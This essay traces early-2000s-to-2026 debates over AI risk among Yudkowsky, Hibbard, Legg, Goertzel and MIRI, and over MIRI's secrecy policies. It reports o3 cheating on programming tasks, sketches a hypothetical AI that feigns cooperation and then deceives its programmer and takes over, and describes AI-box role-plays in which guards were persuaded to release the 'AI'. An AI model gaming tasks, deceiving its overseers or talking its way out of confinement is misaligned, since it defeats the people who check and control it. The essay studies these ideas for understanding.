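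Hibbard (2006) answered on 15 June that people agree very widely about what counts as a human, so an AI that received reinforcement for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He had proposed such a system in 2004, with two layers of processes. One would learn to recognise human happiness, with people's agreement as reinforcement, and the other would learn how to produce it. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise again, because the AI might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

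Hibbard also said that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, which many algorithms might solve, and gave evolution and the human brain as examples. To make his case, Yudkowsky would have to show that the whole framework was inadequate for intelligence, without assuming any particular class of algorithm. That was too much to ask, and it repeated the appeal to unspecified algorithms that Yudkowsky had complained about.

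Yudkowsky's point about labelled examples applies to anything that learns from them, but it shows only that such an AI can go wrong. He had told Hibbard that the proposal would destroy the world, and to support that claim he needed a reason to think that AIs would usually settle on a bad rule. He said that explaining his model of intelligence would be very difficult and that he might not have time to discuss the technical disagreement at length.

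Hibbard assumed that an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy would also value what people meant it to value. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found evidence against this assumption in a much weaker system, OpenAI's o3. The model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, and when METR questioned it afterwards, it replied that it had not done what the user wanted.

### What publishing cost Hibbard

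In his first reply to Hibbard, on 6 June, Yudkowsky said he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had made his mistakes in a peer-reviewed journal. Many AI researchers had made similar ones, he said, but mostly in conversation or on mailing lists, and people don't expect an email written in half an hour to meet the standard of a journal article. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, so after reading Hibbard's book online, he looked through Hibbard's journal articles for a passage with the same ideas.

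Publication also made it harder for Hibbard to change his mind. By 2006 he had repudiated the hard-wired part of his proposal, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticise his 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky refused because the later paper had no paragraph that introduced the idea as clearly to an outsider. He offered to add a footnote saying that Hibbard's proposal had changed, with a link to Hibbard's reply, and the published chapter included a footnote.

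Yudkowsky thought that only one AI proposal, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, was rigorous enough to prevent its author from dodging objections, but explaining it would have taken too much space. Hibbard's idea was easier to criticise in a short chapter because it was public, clear and brief. Researchers can avoid such criticism by keeping their ideas private or vague, so critics who use only published work as examples of failure discourage the openness that makes detailed criticism possible. They could reduce this effect by also describing unpublished versions of the same mistake, without names.

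Publishing did not deter Hibbard, who went on to argue that AI designs should be open source. He had also benefited from Yudkowsky's openness, since he could make the objections in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) only because Yudkowsky had published a definition. Hibbard found that the institute's published work gave no rigorous standard for terms such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken", and warned that a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. He also noticed that an AI would need to be superintelligent before it could work out what "friendliness" meant, and that its programmers would choose the values that guided it until then.

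The institute responded by asking Hibbard, who wanted governments to regulate AI, to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. It was fair to ask him for a constructive alternative because, besides calling the guidelines flawed, he had said that regulation was necessary and would work better.

Yudkowsky accepted that other people could use his own publications in the same way. He told Hibbard that they could legitimately use *Creating Friendly AI* as an example of what not to do, provided they made clear he had moved on. By June 2006 he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result he had rederived. Some of its criticisms of other methods still held, and he concluded, "It is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right."

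### Shane Legg's warning

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post of 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why he had stopped producing designs. He wrote that late in 2002 he had looked back at his 1997 AI proposals, realised what they would have done, and concluded that he had to admit he wasn't ready to write code. This was hard to say among AGI researchers, who respected people who had programmers at work, or at least a plan that needed only funding. The first commenter on the post jokingly demanded to see the code.

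Shane Legg made a more serious objection to Yudkowsky's plan, which he understood to be finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected a solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that waited for one probably wouldn't be first.

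Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't working on Friendliness separately from AGI. He regarded work on Friendliness as AGI research that ruled out a large share of possible designs as unstable, and wrote that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." In saying this he partly conceded Legg's point, because if Friendliness belongs to the whole design, nobody can solve it without working out much of a design. Yudkowsky could say he was doing that, but he had published nothing recent enough for Legg to judge whether he was missing something.

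Yudkowsky also said that he had worked out a handful of basic problems that looked fatal, and that other AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He didn't list them in his reply. Legg was thinking about how to build an AGI himself, and a list would have let him check his ideas for the same faults.

Yudkowsky held Legg to the standard he had set for Corwin, that a plan has to be adequate no matter what rivals are doing. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, agreed that there was no point in reaching AGI sooner by leaving out Friendliness.

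Legg wasn't persuaded, and later in the thread under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he pointed out that Yudkowsky's small group was trying to solve a harder version of the problem than its competitors, with fewer methods. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since that was probably the one that would matter. If someone was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred that it would probably, but not certainly, kill everyone than that its builders had never considered safety. Nesov answered that a plan with a known 1% chance of success might be worth using if disaster was otherwise 99.9% certain, but asked how Legg could know that his plan had even that chance.

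Legg was right that companies would build powerful general-purpose systems before anyone found a robust solution to Friendliness, and the company he later co-founded is one of them. In 2008 he couldn't show that a concrete design would help with safety, but researchers have since learned much of what they know about AI misbehaviour by studying working systems.

### A request for a definition

A commenter called Caledonian asked for less than code or a design. He thought Yudkowsky should at least provide a formal definition of "Friendly" if he wanted people to take his pronouncements seriously. Failing that, Caledonian would accept quantitative evidence about the dangers of AI design.

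A definition would have been fairly safe to publish, because knowing what an AI should aim at doesn't tell anyone how to make it intelligent. Yudkowsky pointed readers of the thread to an earlier document on Coherent Extrapolated Volition, his proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The document describes an aim but gives no test a programmer could run, so it didn't meet Caledonian's request or Hibbard's similar one in 2003.

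Without a definition of "Friendly", people can't say precisely which systems would qualify. Yudkowsky didn't need a definition to claim that a particular AGI would kill everyone, since everybody would agree that this was a failure, but he did need to argue that it would happen.

### Where the claim about Novamente came from

By 2010, strangers were telling Goertzel that the Singularity Institute had proved that OpenCog, the open-source successor to Novamente, would kill all humans if it succeeded. The claim goes back to Yudkowsky, who wrote in January 2005 that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". He added that he would be working for Goertzel if he didn't believe this, but he didn't say that he had proved it.

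Yudkowsky had given Goertzel some of his reasons in an earlier email argument. Goertzel expected to learn from experiments whether an AGI needed a systematic theory of morality. Yudkowsky answered that without such a theory, nobody could know whether the experiments would reveal the need for one. He imagined a programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI will improve only slowly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation is in its interest. The AI behaves well as long as it depends on people, as the programmer's theory predicts. When it becomes far more intelligent, it discovers that cooperation is no longer in its interest, deceives the programmer and takes over.

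This story shows how years of successful tests could leave a fatal mistake undetected, but not how likely that mistake is. Goertzel objected that nothing Yudkowsky had published showed that an AI had no significant chance of turning out moral by accident. Yudkowsky agreed, and said his conclusion came from a large amount of unpublished theory. He argued that a moral AI would need information that humans carry, and that there was too much of it to arise by chance.

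Yudkowsky also suggested how Goertzel could judge a theory he hadn't seen. Goertzel could check the conclusions that were easy to explain and, if they held up, give more weight to the others. For example, Yudkowsky had claimed that AIXI would fail at a kind of problem people find easy. He had described such a problem, although he said he had explained the underlying concept to only two other people.

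It is reasonable to judge an expert who can't explain everything by the objections he can explain, but Yudkowsky's objection to AIXI was weak evidence that he could judge Novamente. A correct objection would show that he understood AIXI, which is a short mathematical definition, whereas Novamente was a large engineering project that worked quite differently. Yudkowsky would have given Goertzel better evidence by predicting, before an experiment, how Novamente would misbehave and why its programmers wouldn't notice.

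Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have expected Novamente to succeed. In 2008 the institute helped fund OpenCog and gave Goertzel the title of Director of Research. When a LessWrong reader asked about this in 2010, Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel each thought the other was mostly harmless. Asked whether he thought so because Goertzel was sane about the danger or because Goertzel couldn't build an AGI, Yudkowsky said it was entirely the second. He therefore believed both that the project would not produce an AGI and that the AGI would be lethal if it did. People who repeated only the sentence from 2005 made Novamente sound like a more immediate threat than he thought it was.

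### Goertzel asks for an argument

Goertzel wrote his "Scary Idea" essay in October 2010, after commenters accused him of risking everyone's life. The think tank IEET also published it. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but had found no clear argument that an AGI without a proof of Friendliness would very probably end the human race. He asked readers to send him a link if he had missed one, and in the meantime reconstructed the argument from four claims.

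- A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible.
- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. He doubted this, since human values have changed throughout history and seem fairly robust.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level. He thought one was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that level to be gradual.
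- A hard takeoff from an AGI that isn't provably Friendly would probably destroy humanity. He had no strong view of the odds, and thought they would depend on features of the AGI that researchers hadn't yet identified.

A written argument would have let readers see how confident they had to be about each step. Suppose disaster requires three things to happen in turn, each with a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened. The chance of disaster is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. To reach 95%, each step would need a chance of about 98%. Either risk would be terrible, but only the higher one fits a claim that success would almost certainly kill everyone.

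Goertzel had once been closer to the institute's view. He praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and the document carried his endorsement. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (2001), he told Yudkowsky that even AIs programmed to be warm towards humans might eventually become indifferent to them. In 2010 he still accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity, but he objected to people who treated this as nearly certain.

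Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI with realistic computing power. A proof would rely on current physics, which might change, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He preferred to build early systems such as "artificial toddlers" and robot helpers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide whether to go further. Yudkowsky's story about a selfish AI is an objection to this plan, because the early results in it would have been reassuring. Goertzel's answer depends on researchers having time to find such mistakes while their systems are still weak.

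Some of the institute's supporters told him the argument was too complex to summarise and that he would understand it if he read LessWrong. Others engaged with his claims. One commenter argued that most possible minds are unsafe, so to build a safe one, AGI researchers would have to be steering towards the safe minds without knowing where they were. If that was implausible, the commenter reasoned, the danger followed from the claims about random minds and fragile values.

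Goertzel replied that nobody proposed to build a random mind. He wanted an AGI with a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, and he wanted people to raise it with care. The number of possible unfriendly minds is weak evidence of the chance of getting one from that process, just as the number of ways to arrange aeroplane parts is weak evidence of how safe an aeroplane is. But engineers know a great deal about which arrangements fly. To settle the question, either side needed evidence about how closely a trained AI's values would match those its trainers intended, and neither had any.

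### The dialogues of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, took up the dispute with Goertzel in messages they exchanged from January to March 2012, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel said that Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, had promised him a systematic argument after the 2010 essay but hadn't produced one. He wanted the institute to withdraw the claim, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a widely shared intuition.

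The argument didn't have to be mathematical. Goertzel's suggested model was the philosopher David Chalmers's paper *The Singularity*, which sets out its premises carefully. He also said he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity. Persuading him would have been much less work for the institute than preventing a dangerous AGI by building a Friendly one first.

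Muehlhauser agreed with the complaint. He wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier. He said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He planned to work through the argument himself and write up his conclusion. He attributed the delay to lack of time and did not say that the argument was dangerous to publish.

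The institute had just released an overview paper by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon. Goertzel mostly agreed with it, but in it they claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. He recalled that Salamon had gone further in 2010, when she told his students that an AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he challenged her, she argued from the case of randomly chosen minds, then said that any risk of extinction was a reason for caution. It is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't support her original claim.

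Goertzel didn't meet his own standard either. He thought a highly intelligent system would probably drift away from a "stupid" goal, such as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, but admitted he had no rigorous argument for this. Muehlhauser objected that an intelligent system can efficiently pursue a goal that seems stupid to people. Goertzel was developing an AGI that could affect everyone, so he had at least as much reason as his critics to write down why he expected it to be safe.

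Ben Goertzel had published a design called GOLEM, for an AI that might keep its original goals as it modified itself. GOLEM required far too much computing power to be built, but he considered it more progress towards Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had made public. He had heard hints that the institute had made great discoveries it hadn't published, which he somewhat doubted but couldn't rule out. His practical project, OpenCog, was about half implemented.

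A LessWrong commenter replied that the argument was simple. The commenter added to Goertzel's list the claim that an AI's goals would become permanent during a hard takeoff, so nobody could later add a human value the designers had left out. This was clear enough for Goertzel to say where he disagreed, although each step still needed a defence. Within three weeks of the last exchange, someone had posted a longer draft summary of the Scary Idea on LessWrong.

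Muehlhauser's dialogue with Pei Wang followed in April. Wang had also published a design, a reasoning system called NARS meant to cope with limited knowledge and computing time. He thought an intelligent system had to adapt, so its behaviour would depend mainly on its education. He compared hoping to design a safe AI to asking that parents only have children who will never become criminals. If he was right, even a complete published design wouldn't let a critic determine whether an AGI would be safe. The critic would also need to know how its owners planned to train it.

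Goertzel and Wang both had AGI projects to defend, but some outsiders were dissatisfied too. One was Karnofsky (2012), who explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why the charity evaluator GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute.

### Whether the argument now exists

Philosophers supplied much of what Goertzel had asked for. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined in detail how an AI could gain decisive power and why its goals might be harmful. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, divided a related argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each. Multiplying these probabilities gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. His report was close to the careful analysis Goertzel had described, but its conclusion was far weaker than the Scary Idea.

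Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defended the strong version in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that developers grow modern AIs through training without understanding what goals result. A superintelligence produced this way would pursue goals its developers never intended, using resources that humans need. Developers couldn't learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. This answers Goertzel's complaint about random minds, since Yudkowsky and Soares reason from how companies actually build AI.

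Goertzel published a rebuttal the same year. He argued that intelligence and compassion tend to develop together, and pointed to the social lives of mammals. In 2010 he had called a similar idea possible but said he wasn't very certain of it. One reader objected that people who are compassionate as individuals still do terrible things as members of armies and companies. Mammals also evolved to care for their young and live in groups, so their compassion may come from that history rather than from intelligence. An AI with a different history could understand compassion without feeling any, just as people understand that evolution favours having many children but still use contraception.

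Yudkowsky and Soares have now put the argument for the Scary Idea in writing, fifteen years after Goertzel asked for it and twenty after Yudkowsky said that a finished Novamente would kill everyone. They did so without publishing an AGI design. Their argument isn't rigorous in the way Goertzel wanted, because the step from unintended goals to certain extinction depends on analogies and on judgements about systems nobody has built. Goertzel's reply has the same weakness, but he no longer has to reconstruct his critics' case before answering it.

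## What the Singularity Institute and MIRI published and withheld

Yudkowsky departed from the institute's early practice of publishing its work when he told Goertzel that his case against Novamente came from unpublished theory. Timelines Wiki lists a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in September 2000, a preliminary *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001, guidelines for other developers on 14 June, and version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June.

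### Open theory and closed code

*Creating Friendly AI* contains nearly 280 pages on the design of an AI's goals. Yudkowsky relied on a separate document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, for the AI's intelligence. He wanted the AI to cope with goals that its programmers had got wrong, so he proposed "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats the goals they typed in as evidence of what they meant. A correction is then better evidence, which gives the AI a reason to accept it. Yudkowsky asked academics and futurists for comments, and imagined a later researcher writing *Creating Friendlier AI* on better principles. He thought a truly perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself to follow those principles.

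*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* is about the intelligence itself. In it Yudkowsky blamed AI's failures partly on "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple principle behind the mind. He instead described what each of the mind's specialised parts should contribute. He also proposed four increasingly demanding tests of an AI's model of the world. The model should fit what the AI senses, predict what it will sense next, help it choose between actions, and let it work backwards from a goal to the steps needed to achieve it. A programmer could learn from the paper what the parts of an AI should do, but would still have to invent most of the algorithms.

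The institute was less open about code. In July 2001 a mailing-list member asked why it didn't start a project on SourceForge, a site where volunteers wrote software together. Yudkowsky replied that the institute might open-source the development of tools. In the same discussion, he described the AI itself as a closed-source project, because coding it would take continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team. This reason was practical and unrelated to danger. A year later, in *Levels of Organization*, he guessed that other researchers had ignored the ideas in Lenat's program Eurisko partly because its source code wasn't open.

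The institute's original aims help explain why it published so much theory. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that the founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence brings greater morality. Anyone who believes this has little reason to hide a design. Bourgon dates the change of focus to around 2003, although Yudkowsky was already writing about how to make an AI Friendly in 2001.

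### Secrecy without a written rule

In 2011 a LessWrong reader wrote that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Carl Shulman, who worked there, disputed this but agreed there was a problem. He said that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the research, had spent several years mainly on blogging and a book, and was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI. Shulman thought the main difficulties were recruitment and secrecy.

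His answer gives two explanations for the missing papers. Yudkowsky may have been too busy to write them, or he may have had them in some form and withheld them out of caution. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason contributed.

Muehlhauser was trying to make the institute more transparent at the time, and he admitted that it had started with almost no transparency. The institute published a strategic plan and monthly progress reports. He opposed publishing board minutes because the institute would then have to explain every decision or face criticism for any that looked arbitrary. Donors could learn more from the new documents about how the institute used its time and money, but the documents didn't include what Yudkowsky had withheld.

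In early 2013 Muehlhauser said that the institute had to decide case by case whether to keep research secret. He was about to meet Yudkowsky and a few others to discuss whether to publish a particular result. The institute would discuss low-risk questions in public, and Yudkowsky was writing a series of posts on open problems in Friendly AI. Muehlhauser also hoped to share safety research with leading AGI developers, while watching for information hazards. He didn't expect the institute to be ahead of those developers in building AGI.

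*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Kaj Sotala and a co-author, explains the institute's caution about publishing. People at the institute had told the co-author that work on Friendliness would settle basic questions about the architecture of any AGI, and that another builder could use the answers to save a lot of effort. Sotala and the co-author thought a less careful team would finish first anyway, and wanted the institute to develop imperfect safety measures for other people's designs.

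Yudkowsky's reply in the comments shows how much he could explain without giving away a design. He argued that if each self-modification has its own independent chance of corrupting an AI's goals, even a tiny chance becomes a near certainty over a billion modifications. With a one-in-a-million chance each time, the probability of getting through all of them safely is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000,000 ≈ e^(−1000)

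which is effectively zero. He thought it might be possible to avoid this because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment, but he didn't explain how. Other AGI designers could use the warning to check their own plans, and it would have been of little help to anyone trying to make an AI more intelligent.

Deciding case by case lets researchers treat an argument like this differently from a working algorithm. But Muehlhauser gave no criteria, so outsiders couldn't check whether the institute applied any consistently.

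### Timeless decision theory

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Timeless decision theory (TDT) was Yudkowsky's answer to puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already inside. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take both win $11,000 on average, while people who take only the second win $990,000. Under TDT, you should take only the second box, because you should choose as if you were fixing the result of a calculation that the predictor has also carried out.

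An AI could face similar choices when it deals with copies of itself or with other AIs that can read its code. The theory is therefore somewhat relevant to Friendly AI, but it doesn't explain how to make a machine learn.

Yudkowsky announced in January 2008 that he had such a theory, but said it would take a long series of posts to explain. In August 2009 Wei Dai posted his own approach, later known as updateless decision theory, on LessWrong, and within days Yudkowsky posted an outline of TDT. The institute published his full paper in 2010. In 2008 Yudkowsky had given lack of time as his reason for not publishing, but the institute also worried about danger. MIRI (2018) quoted board member Anna Salamon as saying that the group had tried "paranoidly" to make sure a later theory wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with TDT.

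Dai later used TDT to argue for more openness. He told Muehlhauser that the LessWrong discussions had produced significant progress on decision theory and, perhaps more importantly, a group of people strongly interested in it, some of whom became the institute's research associates. Dai's own work supports his argument, since he developed updateless decision theory as an outsider and MIRI counts it among TDT's successors. Vladimir Nesov thought the results so far had mainly made the problem clearer. Muehlhauser doubted that open discussion would work as well for the institute's strategy, because people had joined the decision theory discussions once they could see results, whereas nobody would know for years whether a strategy was right.

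Shulman also said that David Chalmers considered the institute's decision theory work a major advance but was frustrated that the institute hadn't done more to tell academic philosophers about it.

Dai also came to worry that decision theory might be dangerous, and admitted he had trouble stopping himself from working on it. He thought safe problems led naturally to unsafe ones. For example, someone trying to define what humanity wants has to ask what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to reasoning under mathematical uncertainty. When Muehlhauser said he and Yudkowsky agreed, Dai asked why nobody had raised the concern when they were discussing whether to publish papers on updateless decision theory.

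Nesov answered that openness might make things worse in the short run and still be worthwhile. He recalled putting the chance that nobody would ever solve Friendly AI at about 97% without early research and 95% with it. He wanted the research to begin in public, where it could attract talented mathematicians, and to become private as it came closer to a working AI.

By 2018 MIRI could report that machine-learning researchers weren't using its decision theories. The fear that TDT would speed up AI had not come true in the eight years since its publication, and public discussion of the theory had produced a successor and several recruits. This is some evidence that the institute was too cautious about TDT, but weaker evidence that it was too cautious about the work it kept secret, because it released only what had passed its checks.

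### The AI-box transcripts

In 2002 Yudkowsky began a series of role-plays about whether people could safely keep an AI confined. He played the AI over a text link, and another person played a guard who could let it out. Under his rules, the players could reveal only the outcome unless both agreed to reveal more. He reported that some guards let him out even though they had been sure they would refuse.

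If readers trust the players, the outcomes show that a human can sometimes persuade a confident guard. Without a transcript, readers can't tell whether the guard found an argument convincing or gave in for a reason that wouldn't apply to a real AI. The rule has a fair defence, since a reader who saw the winning argument would think of a reply at leisure and conclude that he would have resisted. But the players could have shown the transcript to an independent judge, who could have reported what kind of persuasion worked.

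People also disagreed about which safeguards the role-plays had tested. In the comments under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, one reader accepted that Yudkowsky had demonstrated the weakness of boxing, but still wanted a box with automatic triggers as one of several layers of security. Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't boxing, which he defined as a human matching wits with a possibly hostile superhuman mind over a text channel. The reader answered that Yudkowsky had set up his experiments that way, but nobody had to confine an AI so crudely.

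MIRI staff still appeal to demonstrations of this kind. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, the MIRI employee Duncan Sabien wrote that when people proposed isolating AIs and having trusted people guard them, MIRI demonstrated that a sufficiently sophisticated system would have little trouble escaping. The role-plays can't establish this, because they involved no AI and a claim about how easily one would escape needs a success rate under known conditions.

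### The 2014 agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which MIRI released in 2014 as its first research agenda, listed problems for outsiders to work on. Many of them were about AIs that have to reason about themselves.

One problem concerns an AI that builds a successor. The AI would like to trust whatever the successor proves, but if both use the same axioms, it has to assume that everything those axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, rules this out. Writing □P for "the system can prove P", the theorem is

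if the system proves (□P → P), then it proves P

A system that trusted its own proofs of every statement could therefore prove anything, including false statements. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. A safe AI needs some other way to justify trusting its successor.

In 2016 MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, a person might give a 10% chance that some distant digit of pi is a 7, even though the digit is already fixed. Logical induction explains how a reasoner could make such estimates sensibly. This was the theory Salamon said the group had checked for danger.

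MIRI then published results less regularly. In 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, said he had found a solution to the original version of the successor problem. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", and explained that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. MIRI's review of the year still listed the paper as forthcoming. Logicians can check a proof quickly, but they couldn't check this result from the announcement alone.

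### Nondisclosed by default

MIRI had previously decided case by case whether there was a reason to withhold a result. In a post of 22 November 2018, it adopted a general rule that most of its results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". It expected to base most such decisions on a specific benefit to safety.

The rule covered most of MIRI's research, including a programme it had begun in 2017. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their connections to reduce errors. They wanted a method that was as widely useful but produced systems people could understand and direct. They wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and MIRI didn't intend to release the technical details any time soon.

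Several MIRI staff members wrote the explanation, and Soares endorsed and signed it. He said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that would convince any rational person in his position.

His main concern about danger was that nobody could predict where a basic insight would lead. He thought MIRI's results might turn out to be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a calculation by replacing each number with a range, so the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1 is between 1.97 and 2.03. It makes results more reliable but doesn't speed up any computer. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI should spread its results widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might help people build dangerous AI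 if they were like probability theory. MIRI couldn't tell which was the case, so it chose to wait.

Soares admitted that this reason would matter less if AGI were close, because MIRI's ideas wouldn't have time to influence how companies built it. The later success of neural networks makes the reason look weaker than it did in 2018, but he was right not to assume AGI was close when his colleagues disagreed about the timing.

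He also thought secrecy helped researchers think. Many of them avoided ideas that might be dangerous because working out the consequences of each one took so much effort. At MIRI's closed retreats, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The new rule let them develop an idea first and consider publication afterwards. This is plausible, but the evidence was reports from people who knew what the retreats were for, and MIRI gave no comparison of what they produced.

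The remaining reasons were that writing for outsiders took researchers away from their work and that, in Soares's view, most outsiders gained little from reading about half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's current research to Michael Faraday's laboratory journal, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned Faraday's discoveries into equations. The comparison is a poor argument for secrecy, because Faraday published his experiments at length. Even if everyone else was right to wait for the equations, Maxwell had to read about the experiments to build on them.

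Finally, if MIRI waited, it could still release a result later, either to the public or only to other safety groups, whereas it couldn't take back a published paper. But Soares noted that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on the work, and the more likely they were to duplicate it.

### Reactions to the policy

The news site Axios reported the policy in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* and called it the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it useful that one organisation had done this, if only because it would provide data on the consequences.

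*On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a link post on LessWrong by Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, drew mostly sympathetic comments. Ben Pace thought the policy very bad for building a field but sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress. David Manheim recognised the problem of self-censorship from biosecurity, where experts avoid discussing defences in public for fear of giving attackers ideas. He agreed that keeping thought and speech apart has a real downside.

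Donald Hobson objected that MIRI had forgotten about trainees. He thought many of the people who would make the important breakthroughs weren't yet researchers. If MIRI published its work, someone who might join in five years would read it now and arrive already thinking along the right lines. He suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would put up with the poor presentation.

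MIRI partly addressed this by teaching people in person. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and helped run a summer programme with 30 places that drew more than 170 applicants. Those who got in could meet its researchers, but the other 140 or so had to rely on what MIRI published.

The commenter TurnTrout, who planned a dissertation on how to limit an AI's effects, said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's secret insights. Soares had already called the loss of collaboration a real drawback, and invited outside researchers with the same interests to get in touch or join MIRI. The invitation helps people who know their work overlaps with MIRI's, but secrecy makes the overlap harder to notice.

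Two other comments show the kind of criticism MIRI was giving up. John Maxwell pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the best value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and thought this was causing confusion. Charlie Steiner doubted that any alternative to neural networks could avoid their complexity, because a system that recognises cats has to be complicated somewhere. Both were responding to a few paragraphs of general description and could have been more specific about a technical paper, though MIRI's staff may already have considered the same points.

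In practice the policy allowed exceptions. One researcher discussed it with MIRI, and they agreed that the researcher's agenda could stay public. Another participant in that conversation took the policy to mean that a programme should be public, without any bureaucracy, if everyone working on it thought it obviously should be.

### What became of the secret work

In its review of 2018, MIRI tested its public progress against predictions that Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations research, had made at the start of the year. The predictions covered five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

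| Area | Predicted | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an AI models a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How an AI can trust a successor or helper | 2 | 1 |
| How an AI keeps its parts working together | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI's published work fell short of Garrabrant's predictions in three areas and exceeded them in none. MIRI explained that more of its research had stayed private than he expected, so the ratings didn't measure its overall progress. Outsiders would have trouble telling a disappointing year from a productive but secret one. Garrabrant then stopped making these predictions because he couldn't forecast what MIRI would disclose.

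By 2020 the programme begun in 2017 was struggling. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, too hard a problem, or a mistaken underlying theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the research.

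Most of MIRI's other research was also still private. Its 2020 publications included Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. Bourgon explained that MIRI had lost hope of a technical solution in time, while the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and campaigning for such an agreement requires arguing in public. Bourgon called candour a good default for this work, and said the research team would expand partly to communicate its results better.

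MIRI has published much of its recent work openly. In April 2026, its Technical Governance Team published a study of how governments might catch secret training runs during a pause in AI development, and in May it published another on preventing information from leaking out of data centres. By autumn 2026, MIRI was also publishing policy memos and AI StopWatch, a news and analysis service. These publications concern how to restrict AI, so the old worry about helping people build it applies much less.

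It is unclear whether the 2018 rule still applies to technical research. Bourgon didn't mention it in his account of the new strategy. In 2025 Sabien described closed-by-default research as a stance MIRI had adopted years before, but didn't say whether MIRI still held it. He thought people exaggerated how much research MIRI had withheld for fear that publishing it would speed up AI.

### What secrecy cost

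Soares had listed the costs he expected in 2018, and MIRI's later reports allow a rough check on some of them.

| Expected cost | What happened |
|---|---|
| Harder recruitment | MIRI added eight researchers in 2018 and 2019, against a target of about ten |
| Less help for outside researchers | Outsiders couldn't learn from the failed project |
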